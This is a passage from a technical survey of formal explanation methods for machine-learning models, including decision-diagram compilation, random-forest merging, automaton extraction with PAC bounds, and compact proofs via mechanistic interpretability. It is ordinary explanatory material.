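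The assumption of independent features is harder to repair. For COMPAS, the best three-feature explanation that Koriche and Bounia report uses whether a defendant is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Nobody is both over 31 and under 25, so two of the eight combinations are empty, but the calculation treats the two age features as independent and counts those combinations too. The reported relevance of 0.862 therefore includes impossible combinations, and the relevance for real defendants could be higher or lower. Koriche and Bounia name handling realistic distributions, such as those that Bayesian networks describe, as an open problem. The formula for R(S) as a sum of squares depends on independence, so a solution would need a different way to find the important combinations.

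## Translating the whole model into an equivalent readable form

A proven average, such as a relevance of 0.95, leaves some decisions unexplained. The strongest guarantee a global explanation can have is equivalence, which means it gives the same output as the model on every input. Compilation translates the model into an equivalent representation that people or programs can analyse more easily. This can take a lot of computation, but people can use the result to answer both local and global questions.

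### One diagram for both kinds of question

An ordered binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes/no tests. It tests features in the same order on every path, stores identical parts once, and leaves out any test whose outcome makes no difference. With the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the lender's classifier f becomes a diagram with three tests.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job (x1)? (start) | go to the income test | go to the guarantor test |
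| High income (x2)? | approve | refuse |
| Guarantor (x3)? | approve | refuse |

Everyone who follows a path to "approve" gets approved, so the two paths that end there give the class rules "job, high income" and "no job, guarantor". The path for applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) tests only job and income, so {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason. To check another set, such as {x2, x3}, a program fixes those two values, follows both branches of every other test, and confirms that it can reach only "approve". No test involves x4, which proves that x4 is irrelevant for all sixteen applicants.

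For a given feature order, each yes/no function has exactly one diagram of this kind. Two classifiers are therefore equivalent exactly when their diagrams match. The diagram for the competing classifier g has the income and guarantor tests swapped, so comparing it with f's diagram immediately shows that the classifiers differ.

Counting is easy too. A program can combine the diagrams of f and the surrogate h ("approve exactly when income is high") into a diagram of their disagreements. It can then count upwards from the leaves, without listing any applicants, to find that f and h disagree on a quarter of all inputs, so h's fidelity is exactly 75%. With compilation, the hard part of exact counting is building the diagram, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

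A diagram can also be far shorter than a list of rules. For the lender who requires any 16 of 31 conditions, the diagram needs 256 tests instead of 300 million rules, because it only has to track how many conditions the applicant has met and failed so far.

### Bayesian network classifiers

A Bayesian network describes how variables depend probabilistically on each other. A classifier built from one calculates the probability of a class from the features and answers yes if that probability reaches a threshold. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) points out that such a classifier still gives a fixed answer for each input, so one can compile it like any other yes/no function.

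Their example is a university that admits applicants whose probability of admission is at least 50%. The features are work experience, a good grade average, a passed entrance exam and being a first-time applicant. The classifier is naive Bayes, so it treats the features as independent once the class is known. The algorithm branches on one feature at a time. Each branch leaves a smaller classifier with an adjusted starting probability, and the algorithm merges any two branches whose remaining classifiers always make the same decisions.

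Suppose the diagram tests work experience first and grades second. Applicants with experience and good grades always get in, and those with neither never do. Those with only one of the two get in exactly when they are first-time applicants who passed the exam. Their probabilities are 56% with experience and 61% with good grades, both above the threshold, so the two branches can merge. The finished diagram has five tests and keeps all of the model's decisions, but not its probabilities.

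For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes/no features, the number of nodes in the diagram grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). The diagram is widest near the middle, because it has few branches near the top and few distinct remaining classifiers near the bottom. Shih and colleagues also prove that compilation is NP-hard, by showing that a fast compiler would solve the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. They build a classifier in which each feature adds one of the numbers to a score or subtracts it. If an equal split exists, some inputs tie at the threshold, and fewer than half of all inputs count as positive. This can be checked quickly by counting the positive inputs on the diagram.

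Their case study predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The classifier is 91.0% accurate and compiles into 630 nodes, which cover all 65,536 possible voting records. One Republican's classification has 30 minimal sufficient reasons, the shortest with nine votes. Across all decisions there are 506 such reasons, each with 9 to 13 votes. This is a complete and proven account of a real classifier, but few people would want to read it.

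The diagram also let Shih and colleagues combine local explanations without leaving any out. For each of the 32,256 possible records that the classifier labels Republican, they found the smallest groups of yes-votes that would keep the label if the member's other yes-votes became no. The most common group was the yes-votes on a physician fee freeze, aid to El Salvador and crime. These were the three issues with the fewest Republican no-votes in the data.

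### Faster compilation in 2026

In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) compile Bayesian networks of any structure, with any number of classes. Their algorithm tries to decide a case before examining every feature. The remaining features often relate to the class only through a few intermediate variables. If one class is less probable than another for every combination of values of those variables, the remaining features can't change that, so the algorithm can decide the whole branch.

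The new program finished 492 of 554 test problems within the four-hour limit for each, and the earlier one finished 166. The table shows four hard problems from a network called andes, each with 22 yes/no features, so about 4.2 million possible inputs.

| Target variable | Time, earlier program | Time, new program | Nodes, earlier | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
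| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The speedup is large, but all these problems have only two classes because the earlier program can't handle more. The multi-class result comes from a small medical example with 18 possible patients and three types of disease. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate gets a diagnosis of type 2. High blood pressure and a positive scan together guarantee this diagnosis. So does low or high blood pressure together with a normal or high heart rate.

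The compiled formulas can also explain why the diagnosis is not a particular other type. Changing only the blood pressure to normal changes the diagnosis from type 2 to type 1. A diagnosis of type 0 requires at least two changes, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

### Binary neural networks

A neural network is harder to compile because its units feed into one another. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) restricts the problem to networks with yes/no inputs and units that output only 0 or 1, so each unit is a small yes/no classifier. One of the paper's examples outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. This requires at least one of A and B to be 1 if C is 0, and both if C is 1.

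The program compiles each unit separately and connects the results in the same way as the network, which gives one large logical circuit. This circuit is equivalent to the network but not yet easy to analyse, so the program converts it part by part, from the inputs to the output, into a sentential decision diagram, which is more general than an ordered decision diagram and can be exponentially smaller.

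Shi and colleagues compiled a neural network into a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The network distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy in black-and-white images of 256 pixels, and about 10⁷⁷ such images are possible. It is small, with 59 units by the layout they describe. They trained it with units whose outputs vary smoothly and then replaced these with units that output only 0 or 1, so the diagram is exactly equivalent to the network after the replacement but not to the one they trained.

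For one image of a zero, the diagram shows that three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the network's classification. Shi and colleagues kept those three and changed others until the picture looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The diagram also shows which pixels can push the decision in only one direction and which have no effect at all. Some of the pixels with no effect are near the middle of the image. They are connected to a unit in the network, but that unit does not affect the output.

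They also computed robustness, the smallest number of pixels that must change to reverse a decision. Two networks with the same design, trained to distinguish ones from twos, had similar accuracy but very different robustness.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
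| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The average over all possible images is an exact global figure that combines about 10⁷⁷ local ones. A solver that looks for one counterexample at a time couldn't produce it. But most of those images look like random noise, and the network's decisions about real digits are much easier to reverse. The average over test images is therefore more useful to someone planning to use the network.

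The precision of the weights limits what can be compiled. If the weights are whole numbers, the size of a unit's diagram grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs times the total size of the weights and threshold. Each extra decimal digit makes the weights and threshold ten times larger when they are converted to whole numbers. For a single unit with 256 inputs, Shi and colleagues kept 98.6% accuracy with two digits, but all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory.

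### Merging a random forest into one diagram

Each tree in a random forest is readable, but to understand a prediction, a reader would have to follow hundreds of trees and count their votes. In *Large Random Forests*, Gossen and Steffen (2019) merge the trees into an algebraic decision diagram, whose leaves can hold any kind of value. They turn each tree into a diagram and combine the diagrams one by one, so that each leaf lists how every tree voted. They then replace each list with the number of votes per class, and finally with the winning class.

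A forest of three trees can reproduce the lender's classifier f. One tree approves people with a high income, another approves people with a guarantor, and the third approves people whose answers about job and income match. Merging the trees works as follows, with the features in the order x1, x2, x3.

| What each leaf records | Tests | Different leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The vote of each tree | 7 | 8 |
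| The number of votes for approval | 5 | 4 |
| The majority decision | 3 | 2 |

The last row is the three-test diagram for f. The program can replace the counts with a winner only at the end, because the winners in two halves of a forest don't determine the winner in the whole forest.

With numerical features, merging also creates paths that no input can follow. In a forest that classifies iris flowers, a path might require a petal to be both shorter than 2.45 cm and at least 2.7 cm long. Gossen and Steffen use a solver to remove such paths after each merge. Without this step, their method would hardly work for more than 100 trees.

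With it, they merged forests of 10,000 trees. A forest for breast cancer data shrank from 5,494,682 nodes to 3,760, and one for congressional voting data shrank from 988,358 to 1,148. The average number of steps to classify a voting record fell from 69,217 to 8.3. The exact copies are smaller because merging removes the huge amount of repetition in these forests.

*Language-Driven Engineering* (2024) describes three outputs that Forest GUMP, a web tool, produces with this method, matching three explanation problems from earlier surveys. The first is a complete diagram of the forest, which has 12 nodes in an example that classifies irises. The second is a yes/no diagram that characterises one species by merging the others into a single "not this one" answer. The third explains one flower's classification by highlighting its path through the diagram. *Explanation Paradigms Leveraging Analytic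 Intuition (ExPLAIn)* (Jansen, Nolte and Steffen, 2023) reports that the tool can also decide whether two forests are equivalent and provide evidence if they are not.

### When the merged forest explodes

Other forests grow enormously when merged. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, cite an earlier experiment on a waveform dataset in which a forest with 21 features, 15 trees and 465 nodes became an algebraic decision diagram with 33.9 million nodes. Gossen and Steffen's examples mostly have fewer features or only a few values per feature, which probably explains much of the difference.

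Ji and Darwiche avoid the explosion at first by building a circuit around a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order. When the values are yes/no votes, "or" gives the larger of two values and "and" gives the smaller, so the whole network is simple logic. After the network sorts the votes of the lender's three trees with approvals first, its second output is "yes" exactly when at least two trees approve. Even with 1,000 trees per forest, the largest set of circuits had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build.

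These circuits are compact, but many questions about them are still hard to answer. A second algorithm therefore turns them into decision diagrams from which a program can quickly compute the reasons for any decision. The table shows the averages per class for six of the 19 datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the circuit | Nodes in the diagrams | Time for the diagrams |
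|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,830 | 2,355 | 39 | 1.1 s |
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 s |
| Phoneme | 5 | 64 | 1,816 | 1,849 | 46,577 | 288 s |
| Ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 403 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

The size of a forest does not reliably predict the size of its diagrams. The threeOf9 forest shrinks to 39 nodes, probably because its 100 trees all approximate one simple rule. The wine forest has only 403 nodes, but its diagrams have over 6,000 times as many.

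### Networks with piecewise linear units

ReLU networks can take and produce any numbers, so diagrams with only yes/no inputs and outputs aren't enough. In 2023, Schlüter, Nolte, Murtovi and Steffen introduced typed affine decision structures, which are similar to decision trees. Each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the output.

The translation uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables instead of numbers and considers both cases whenever the program could go either way. Each ReLU unit gives two cases, one for a positive input and one for an output of 0. For example, the network

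ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x3 − x1)

has two hidden units and gives the same answers as f on yes/no inputs. Its translation has four cases.

| x1 + x2 > 1? | x3 > x1? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x2 + x3 − 1 |
| yes | no | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| no | yes | x3 − x1 |
| no | no | 0 |

The table is exact for every real-valued input. On yes/no inputs, the first case can't occur, because it needs x1 to be 1 and x3 to be greater than 1. The second case then means a job and a high income, and the third means a guarantor and no job. These are the same two rules as in the diagram for f.

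According to Jansen and colleagues, a program can also add, subtract and compare these structures. To check whether two networks are equivalent, it can subtract one network's structure from the other's and look for an input where the difference isn't zero. The same subtraction can show whether the networks' outputs always stay within a chosen distance of each other.

The main obstacle is the number of cases, which can double with each hidden unit, although many of the cases may be impossible. A single layer of 100 units that reads ten features can still divide the feature space into as many as 19 trillion regions, each with its own formula. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble scaling. They describe an extension that translates the network only for inputs that satisfy a stated condition. It can also use principal component analysis, which summarises many features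 with a few combinations of them, to make local properties easier to prove.

### Asking local and global questions in one language

Most explanation tools use a separate algorithm for each kind of question. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), Arenas and colleagues proposed a common language for these questions, a logic called FOIL. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 1, 0 or unspecified. y ⊆ x means that x has every value specified in y. Full(x) means that x specifies every feature, and Pos(x) means that x is full and the classifier labels it positive.

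The question whether a partial input y forces approval, as a class rule does, then becomes

∀z: (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → Pos(z).

For a full input x with y ⊆ x, the question whether y is a sufficient reason for x's outcome is

∀z: (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x)).

If x is the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), the second formula expresses a local question. Adding "for every x" or "for some x" makes it a question about the whole model. To require that y be minimal, one adds the condition that no smaller part of y passes the same test. The formula therefore makes the relationship between local and global explanations explicit, which directly meets one of the three demands.

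Evaluating such formulas is harder than writing them. Four yes/no features give 81 partial inputs, and thirty give about 206 trillion. Arenas and colleagues prove that some fixed questions are NP-hard to answer even for decision trees. They also identify easier cases. For example, any FOIL question takes polynomial time to answer for ordered diagrams that test every feature and have a width below a fixed limit.

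FOIL also can't be used to ask for the smallest sufficient reason, because ⊆ doesn't compare the sizes of two sets when neither contains the other. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2024), by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, adds a way to compare sizes and restricts how questions can combine "for every" and "for some". A program can then answer each question about a decision tree with a polynomial number of calls to a solver.

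### Is an exact copy any easier to read?

An exact copy of a complicated model may be as unreadable as the original, and it can be much larger, as with the wine forest. Even a simple rule can produce a large diagram if the diagram tests the features in a bad order. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one of 15 pairs. The diagram needs 30 nodes if it tests the conditions pair by pair, but 65,534 if it tests the first condition of every pair before any of the second conditions.

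A short diagram can also give unnecessarily long reasons. Marques-Silva warns that even models usually considered interpretable, such as decision trees, can give explanations with arbitrarily many redundant conditions. If the diagram for f tests income first, guarantor second and job last, it needs five tests instead of three. An applicant with a job, a high income and no guarantor then passes through all three features, although job and income are enough. Reading a path therefore does not reliably give a minimal reason, but a program can shorten the path by deleting conditions, and each check on the diagram is fast.

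Choosing a better order, recording only the winning class and removing impossible paths can all make the copy smaller while keeping it exact. But once the order is fixed, an ordered diagram is already as small as it can be, and shrinking it further would require accepting some errors.

Another solution is to translate the model for only part of the feature space. For people with permanent jobs, the diagram for f shrinks to a single test of income and remains exact. This works well if the model is simple within each group that matters, but each group needs its own diagram, and together the diagrams may be as large as the original.

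A third option, probably the best for large diagrams, is to keep the diagram inside a program and show people only the answers to their questions. For example, Ji and Darwiche's diagrams for the ionosphere forest have over half a million nodes per class, but they show that a decision can be reversed by changing 1.73 features on average. Some answers are still too long, since the forest's decisions have an average of 761 minimal sufficient reasons each, which took 77 seconds to list.

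The user also has to ask a question that reveals the relevant behaviour. Users can distinguish the classifiers f and g by asking whether they ever disagree, but not by asking which features matter.

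## Approximate descriptions with a proven error bound

An exact copy of a model can need millions of nodes, and a shorter description usually has to be wrong about some inputs. The shorter description can still be useful as a guarantee if someone proves a limit on how often it is wrong. Surrogates usually have no such limit, but random testing can provide one that holds with a stated confidence. For a few small networks, researchers have also proved limits from the weights, using an explanation of how the network computes its answers.

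### What 300 test inputs can prove

Suppose an analyst settles on a surrogate and then draws m test inputs independently from some distribution. If the surrogate disagrees with the model on more than a share e of that distribution, a single test input misses the problem with probability below 1 − e. All m inputs miss it with probability below

(1 − e)ᵐ ≤ exp(−em),

which is at most d once m ≥ ln(1/d)/e. For e = 1% and d = 5%, m is about 300. So if the surrogate and the model agree on all 300 inputs, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 1% of the distribution. The formula contains neither the number of features nor the size of the model, so 300 inputs are enough for any model.

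The surrogate h, "approve exactly when income is high", disagrees with the lender's classifier f on a quarter of the feature space, so this test would find a disagreement within eleven random applicants with more than 95% probability. But if every test applicant has a permanent job, h passes however many are tested, and the bound holds only for applicants with permanent jobs.

An error bound proven for one distribution carries over to another only as far as the two overlap. If no kind of applicant is more than three times as common in the new population as in the old one, an error of 1% can grow to at most 3%. If the new population includes applicants of a kind the old one lacked, the surrogate could be wrong about all of them.

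The analyst must also choose the surrogate before seeing the test inputs. An analyst who tries 1,000 surrogates on the same inputs and keeps one that passes needs ln(1,000/d)/e inputs, or about 990, because any of them might pass by luck.

### Learning an automaton from questions

Before a random test can check a surrogate, someone has to find one. Researchers have a systematic way to do this for models that read sequences, such as recurrent neural networks, which take in one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, their internal state, after each one. The surrogate is usually a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed table of moves between them. An automaton gives an answer for sequences of every length, so it describes behaviour over an infinite set of inputs.

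The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the model's output on one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the model on every sequence and, if not, returns a sequence on which they differ.

For example, a lender's network might read payment histories and refuse anyone who has ever missed two payments in a row. The learner first queries the network on three histories, which are the empty history, a single payment and a single missed payment. The network approves all three, so the learner proposes a one-state automaton that approves everyone. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "missed, missed". The learner then records the network's answer for each history, both as it stands and with one more missed payment added to the end.

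| History | Answer now | Answer after another missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| none | approve | approve |
| paid | approve | approve |
| missed | approve | refuse |
| missed, missed | refuse | refuse |

The table has three different rows of answers, so the next automaton, which is exactly right, has three states: no miss last month, one miss last month, and two misses in a row at some point.

Mayr (2019) notes in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, his thesis on this method, that L* runs in time polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. By contrast, finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labelled sequences is NP-complete. This is one reason to query the network instead of learning an automaton from its training data. Another is that the training data may not be available.

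Running the network answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are harder. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states that whether a program matches an automaton is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every program, so practical applications only approximate the check.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the equivalence query using the network's internal states. They divide the possible states into regions, starting with just one, and build a rough automaton with one state per region. A program then explores the rough automaton and the learner's automaton in parallel. When the two conflict, it runs the network on the sequences involved. If the learner's automaton is wrong about one, that sequence is the counterexample.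 Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the program splits one of them.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, and every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But the search ends when the two automata agree, and Weiss and colleagues state that this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

| Language the network learned | Automaton extracted | Agreement with the network |
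|---|---|---|
| Seven standard test languages | correct for all seven, at most 5 states | not reported separately |
| Nine random languages, each needing 10 states | 10 or 11 states eight times, 155 once | at least 99.8% on average |
| Balanced brackets | correct up to 8 levels of nesting | 99.98% on the training set |
| Simple email addresses | 134 states when time ran out | close to random guessing |

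Extraction took under two seconds for each of the seven standard languages. In 54 experiments on random languages, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. In one of the other 18, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, so the gap in the guarantee matters in practice.

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, because it would have to count without limit. With each counterexample, the learner's automaton handled one more level of nesting. When Weiss and colleagues replaced the search through regions with random sequences for the equivalence query, the learner reached only two or three levels, and agreement fell to 87% for one network and 94% for the other. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training sequences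 correctly.

A statistical bound applies only to the distribution the test examples came from. The email network classified all 2,000 test addresses correctly, so by the formula above its error would be below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Yet the extraction program soon found that the network accepted "25.net" as an email address. The invalid addresses in its data were altered versions of valid ones, and the bound doesn't cover other kinds of strings. The network had apparently learned something too irregular for any small automaton to describe.

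### Adding a probabilistic guarantee

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns an automaton from a neural network. The automaton is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with confidence 1 − d, its error is at most e. The algorithm treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture.

PAC learning replaces the equivalence query with random tests. The learner may propose many automata, and any inaccurate one could pass by luck, so the tests have to become stricter with each round. One way is to allow a failure probability of d/2 in the first round, d/4 in the second, and so on, for a total of at most d. Round i then needs (ln(1/d) + i ln 2)/e random sequences, where e is the allowed error. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is 369 sequences in the first round and 993 in the tenth.

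If the learner runs out of time, its last automaton has failed its test, so only a weaker bound applies. For example, if that automaton is wrong on 15 of 300 fresh sequences, its error is below about 8%, with 95% confidence.

A PAC guarantee can hold for an automaton that omits the model's only rule. Suppose the customers of the lender that reads payment histories miss 1% of their payments, independently, and each history covers 12 months. Only about 0.11% of histories then contain two misses in a row, which is what the model rejects. An automaton that approves everyone would pass a test of 369 histories about two times in three. Its error is below 1%, so the guarantee holds even though the explanation leaves out missed payments.

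A more targeted approach is to learn only the sequences that violate a requirement. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn an automaton for the sequences that a network accepts even though they break a stated property. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) similarly combines learning with random checks and reports finding misclassified inputs faster than random sampling alone. A loop in the learned automaton often produces a family of errors, which gives more information about what is wrong with the network than a single counterexample does.

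### Transformers and numerical sequences

Transformers process a whole sequence together and have no internal state that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first builds a model with continuous states that simulates the transformer, then applies L* to that model. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the result describes the intermediate model, a recurrent network, rather than the transformer. It instead extracts Moore machines, automata in which each state has an output, directly from the transformer. The objection is fair, but an analyst could still get a bound from the two-step method. If the intermediate network disagrees with the transformer on at most 1% of inputs from some distribution, and the automaton disagrees with the intermediate network on at most 1% of inputs from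 the same distribution, then the automaton disagrees with the transformer on at most 2%.

Ordinary automata need a fixed alphabet, which suits text better than prices or sensor readings. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses automata that can also store a few numbers in registers and compare later numbers with them. One example stores the last low, the last high and the previous price in three registers, and recognises an upward trend in which each high and each low exceeds the one before.

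Their program learns such an automaton from a network's answers and tests it on freshly sampled sequences. When the automaton and the network agree on a sequence, the program checks whether a small change to that sequence could alter the automaton's answer. This check is exact and covers altered sequences of every length, including those with added or deleted values. If the program finds such a change, it runs the network on the altered sequence. If the network's answer changes too, this proves that the network is unstable there. Otherwise, the automaton was wrong and the program revises it.

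The exact check takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers, but the time grows exponentially with that number. The result is a proof for the automaton but only a PAC guarantee for the network, relative to the distribution of the samples. Hong and colleagues tested the method on artificial languages and on handwritten digits presented as sequences.

A single automaton usefully links global and local explanations, since it describes the general pattern and also shows how robust each decision is. For example, two stretches of S&P 500 prices from 2024 both count as upward trends, but a slight fall in the last price would reverse the answer for only one of them.

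### A proof that follows the network's mechanism

None of these methods uses the network's weights in its proof. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, offers a way to do so. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy using an account of how the transformer works.

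The transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must return the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, a component that mixes information from the four positions using weights it calculates. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

The head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by one, then copies the weighted mixture to the output. The largest number usually dominates, and it still gets about 53% of the weight when the other three are each only one smaller. The order of the numbers has almost no influence.

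In each proof, a mathematical argument first shows that a calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights a transformer of this design might have. A computer then performs the calculation on the trained weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation, and they compare 102 ways of calculating the bound. The table gives averages for five of them over the 151 models.

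| How the proof works | Operations, roughly | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about groups of smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify a minor part of the network crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

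The proof with 34 million operations uses sequences that contain at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right about a sequence if it is right about every simplified version that keeps the largest and last numbers and takes its other values from the original. For 5, 17, 40, 9, these versions include 5, 5, 40, 9 and 17, 17, 40, 9. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the full check, and the proven accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

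Shorter proofs can't check all combinations of three numbers, so they treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. The resulting bound can be much looser than necessary. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score for even numbers and subtracts 1 for odd numbers, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 2, but adding the separate worst cases gives −2. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases, which accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

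The losses grow as simplifications accumulate. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and their product is very close to a simple matrix that depends only on the size of each number. Simplifying the product directly causes little error. Simplifying the four matrices separately, and assuming that their errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof then guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, this method will be much harder to apply to deeper networks.

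A random test would usually give a tighter bound for these models. A model with 99.92% accuracy has about a 79% chance of getting all 300 sequences in a random test right, and that result would show with 95% confidence that its error is at most 1%. The compact proof gives a looser bound that is certain, and it also tests whether the account of the mechanism is correct.

### Circuits that provably do the network's work

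A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually replace the outputs of all the other parts with constants, such as zero or an average, and compare the results with those of the full network on sample inputs. Replacing the outputs is called patching. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to extend the comparison from sample inputs to every input in a stated region.

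A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in the region, when the parts of the network outside the circuit are set to fixed values. It is patching-robust if its output on certain reference inputs stays within δ of the full network's output even when those outside parts take any values they could produce for some input in a region. To prove either guarantee, the verifier analyses the network and the circuit side by side as one combined network.

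In the small network that matches f on yes/no inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x3 − x1), the second unit always outputs 0 for people with permanent jobs. The first unit alone, with the second set to 0, is therefore an input-robust circuit with no error over that group. The circuit fails if the second unit may take values that it produces for people without permanent jobs, because an applicant with a permanent job and a low income could then get approval.

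Hadad and colleagues use the deletion algorithm to search for small circuits, removing parts of the network instead of features. The search can stop too early when parts cancel each other out. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, but removing the first two together changes nothing.

They prove that deletion returns a subset-minimal circuit if one requires both guarantees together and two conditions hold. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of internal values from different inputs must be possible for some input. The second condition fails for f's small network, because no applicant makes both units output 1. In a deeper network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so the condition can hold only if the second layer's values never change over the region. The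 theorem therefore seems to apply to few real networks. The robustness guarantees don't depend on the theorem, since the verifier checks each circuit directly.

The experiments used four image networks. The circuits' parts were neurons in the network for MNIST digits, and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, GTSRB traffic signs and TaxiNet runway images. Each circuit had to work for three images and all slightly altered versions of them. In the table, "tested" circuits agreed with the network on the three images themselves, and "proven" circuits are input-robust.

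| Network | Parts | Tested circuit, average size | Tested circuits that were robust | Proven circuit, average size | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The guarantee adds only a few parts to the circuits. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, though, because the rival method used no altered images. Adding randomly sampled images from the region would have strengthened the rival method without requiring a verifier.

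The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the circuit gives the same answer as the full network. For the three classification networks, the results in the table limit only how much the correct class's score can change, to 2 points for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB, so another class could still score higher in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues also tested a stricter condition that keeps the correct class's score above the runner-up's.

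These circuits explain the network only near a few images, and they quickly become too large to be useful summaries as that region expands. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on how much each MNIST pixel could change from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. A circuit that works for every possible image might well be the whole network.

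### Is a proven bound an explanation?

The rule "return the largest number" is a very short surrogate for the transformer that finds the largest number. Since this rule defines the correct answer, the surrogate's fidelity equals the transformer's accuracy. Gross and colleagues' result is therefore also a global explanation with a proven error bound, covering all 16.8 million inputs. The proof can also certify single answers, because the model must be right about any sequence whose simplified versions all pass.

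However, we learn very little about how a model works from the error bound alone. We can get the best possible bound by running the model on every sequence, without understanding how it works. The same bound can also hold for very different models. For example, h has 75% fidelity to both f and g.

The length of the proof connects the bound to the mechanism. A short proof has to skip most of the cases, which it can do only if its account of the network is roughly right. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence for the account it uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) classifies compact proofs as a method for assessing explanations that researchers obtained by other means.

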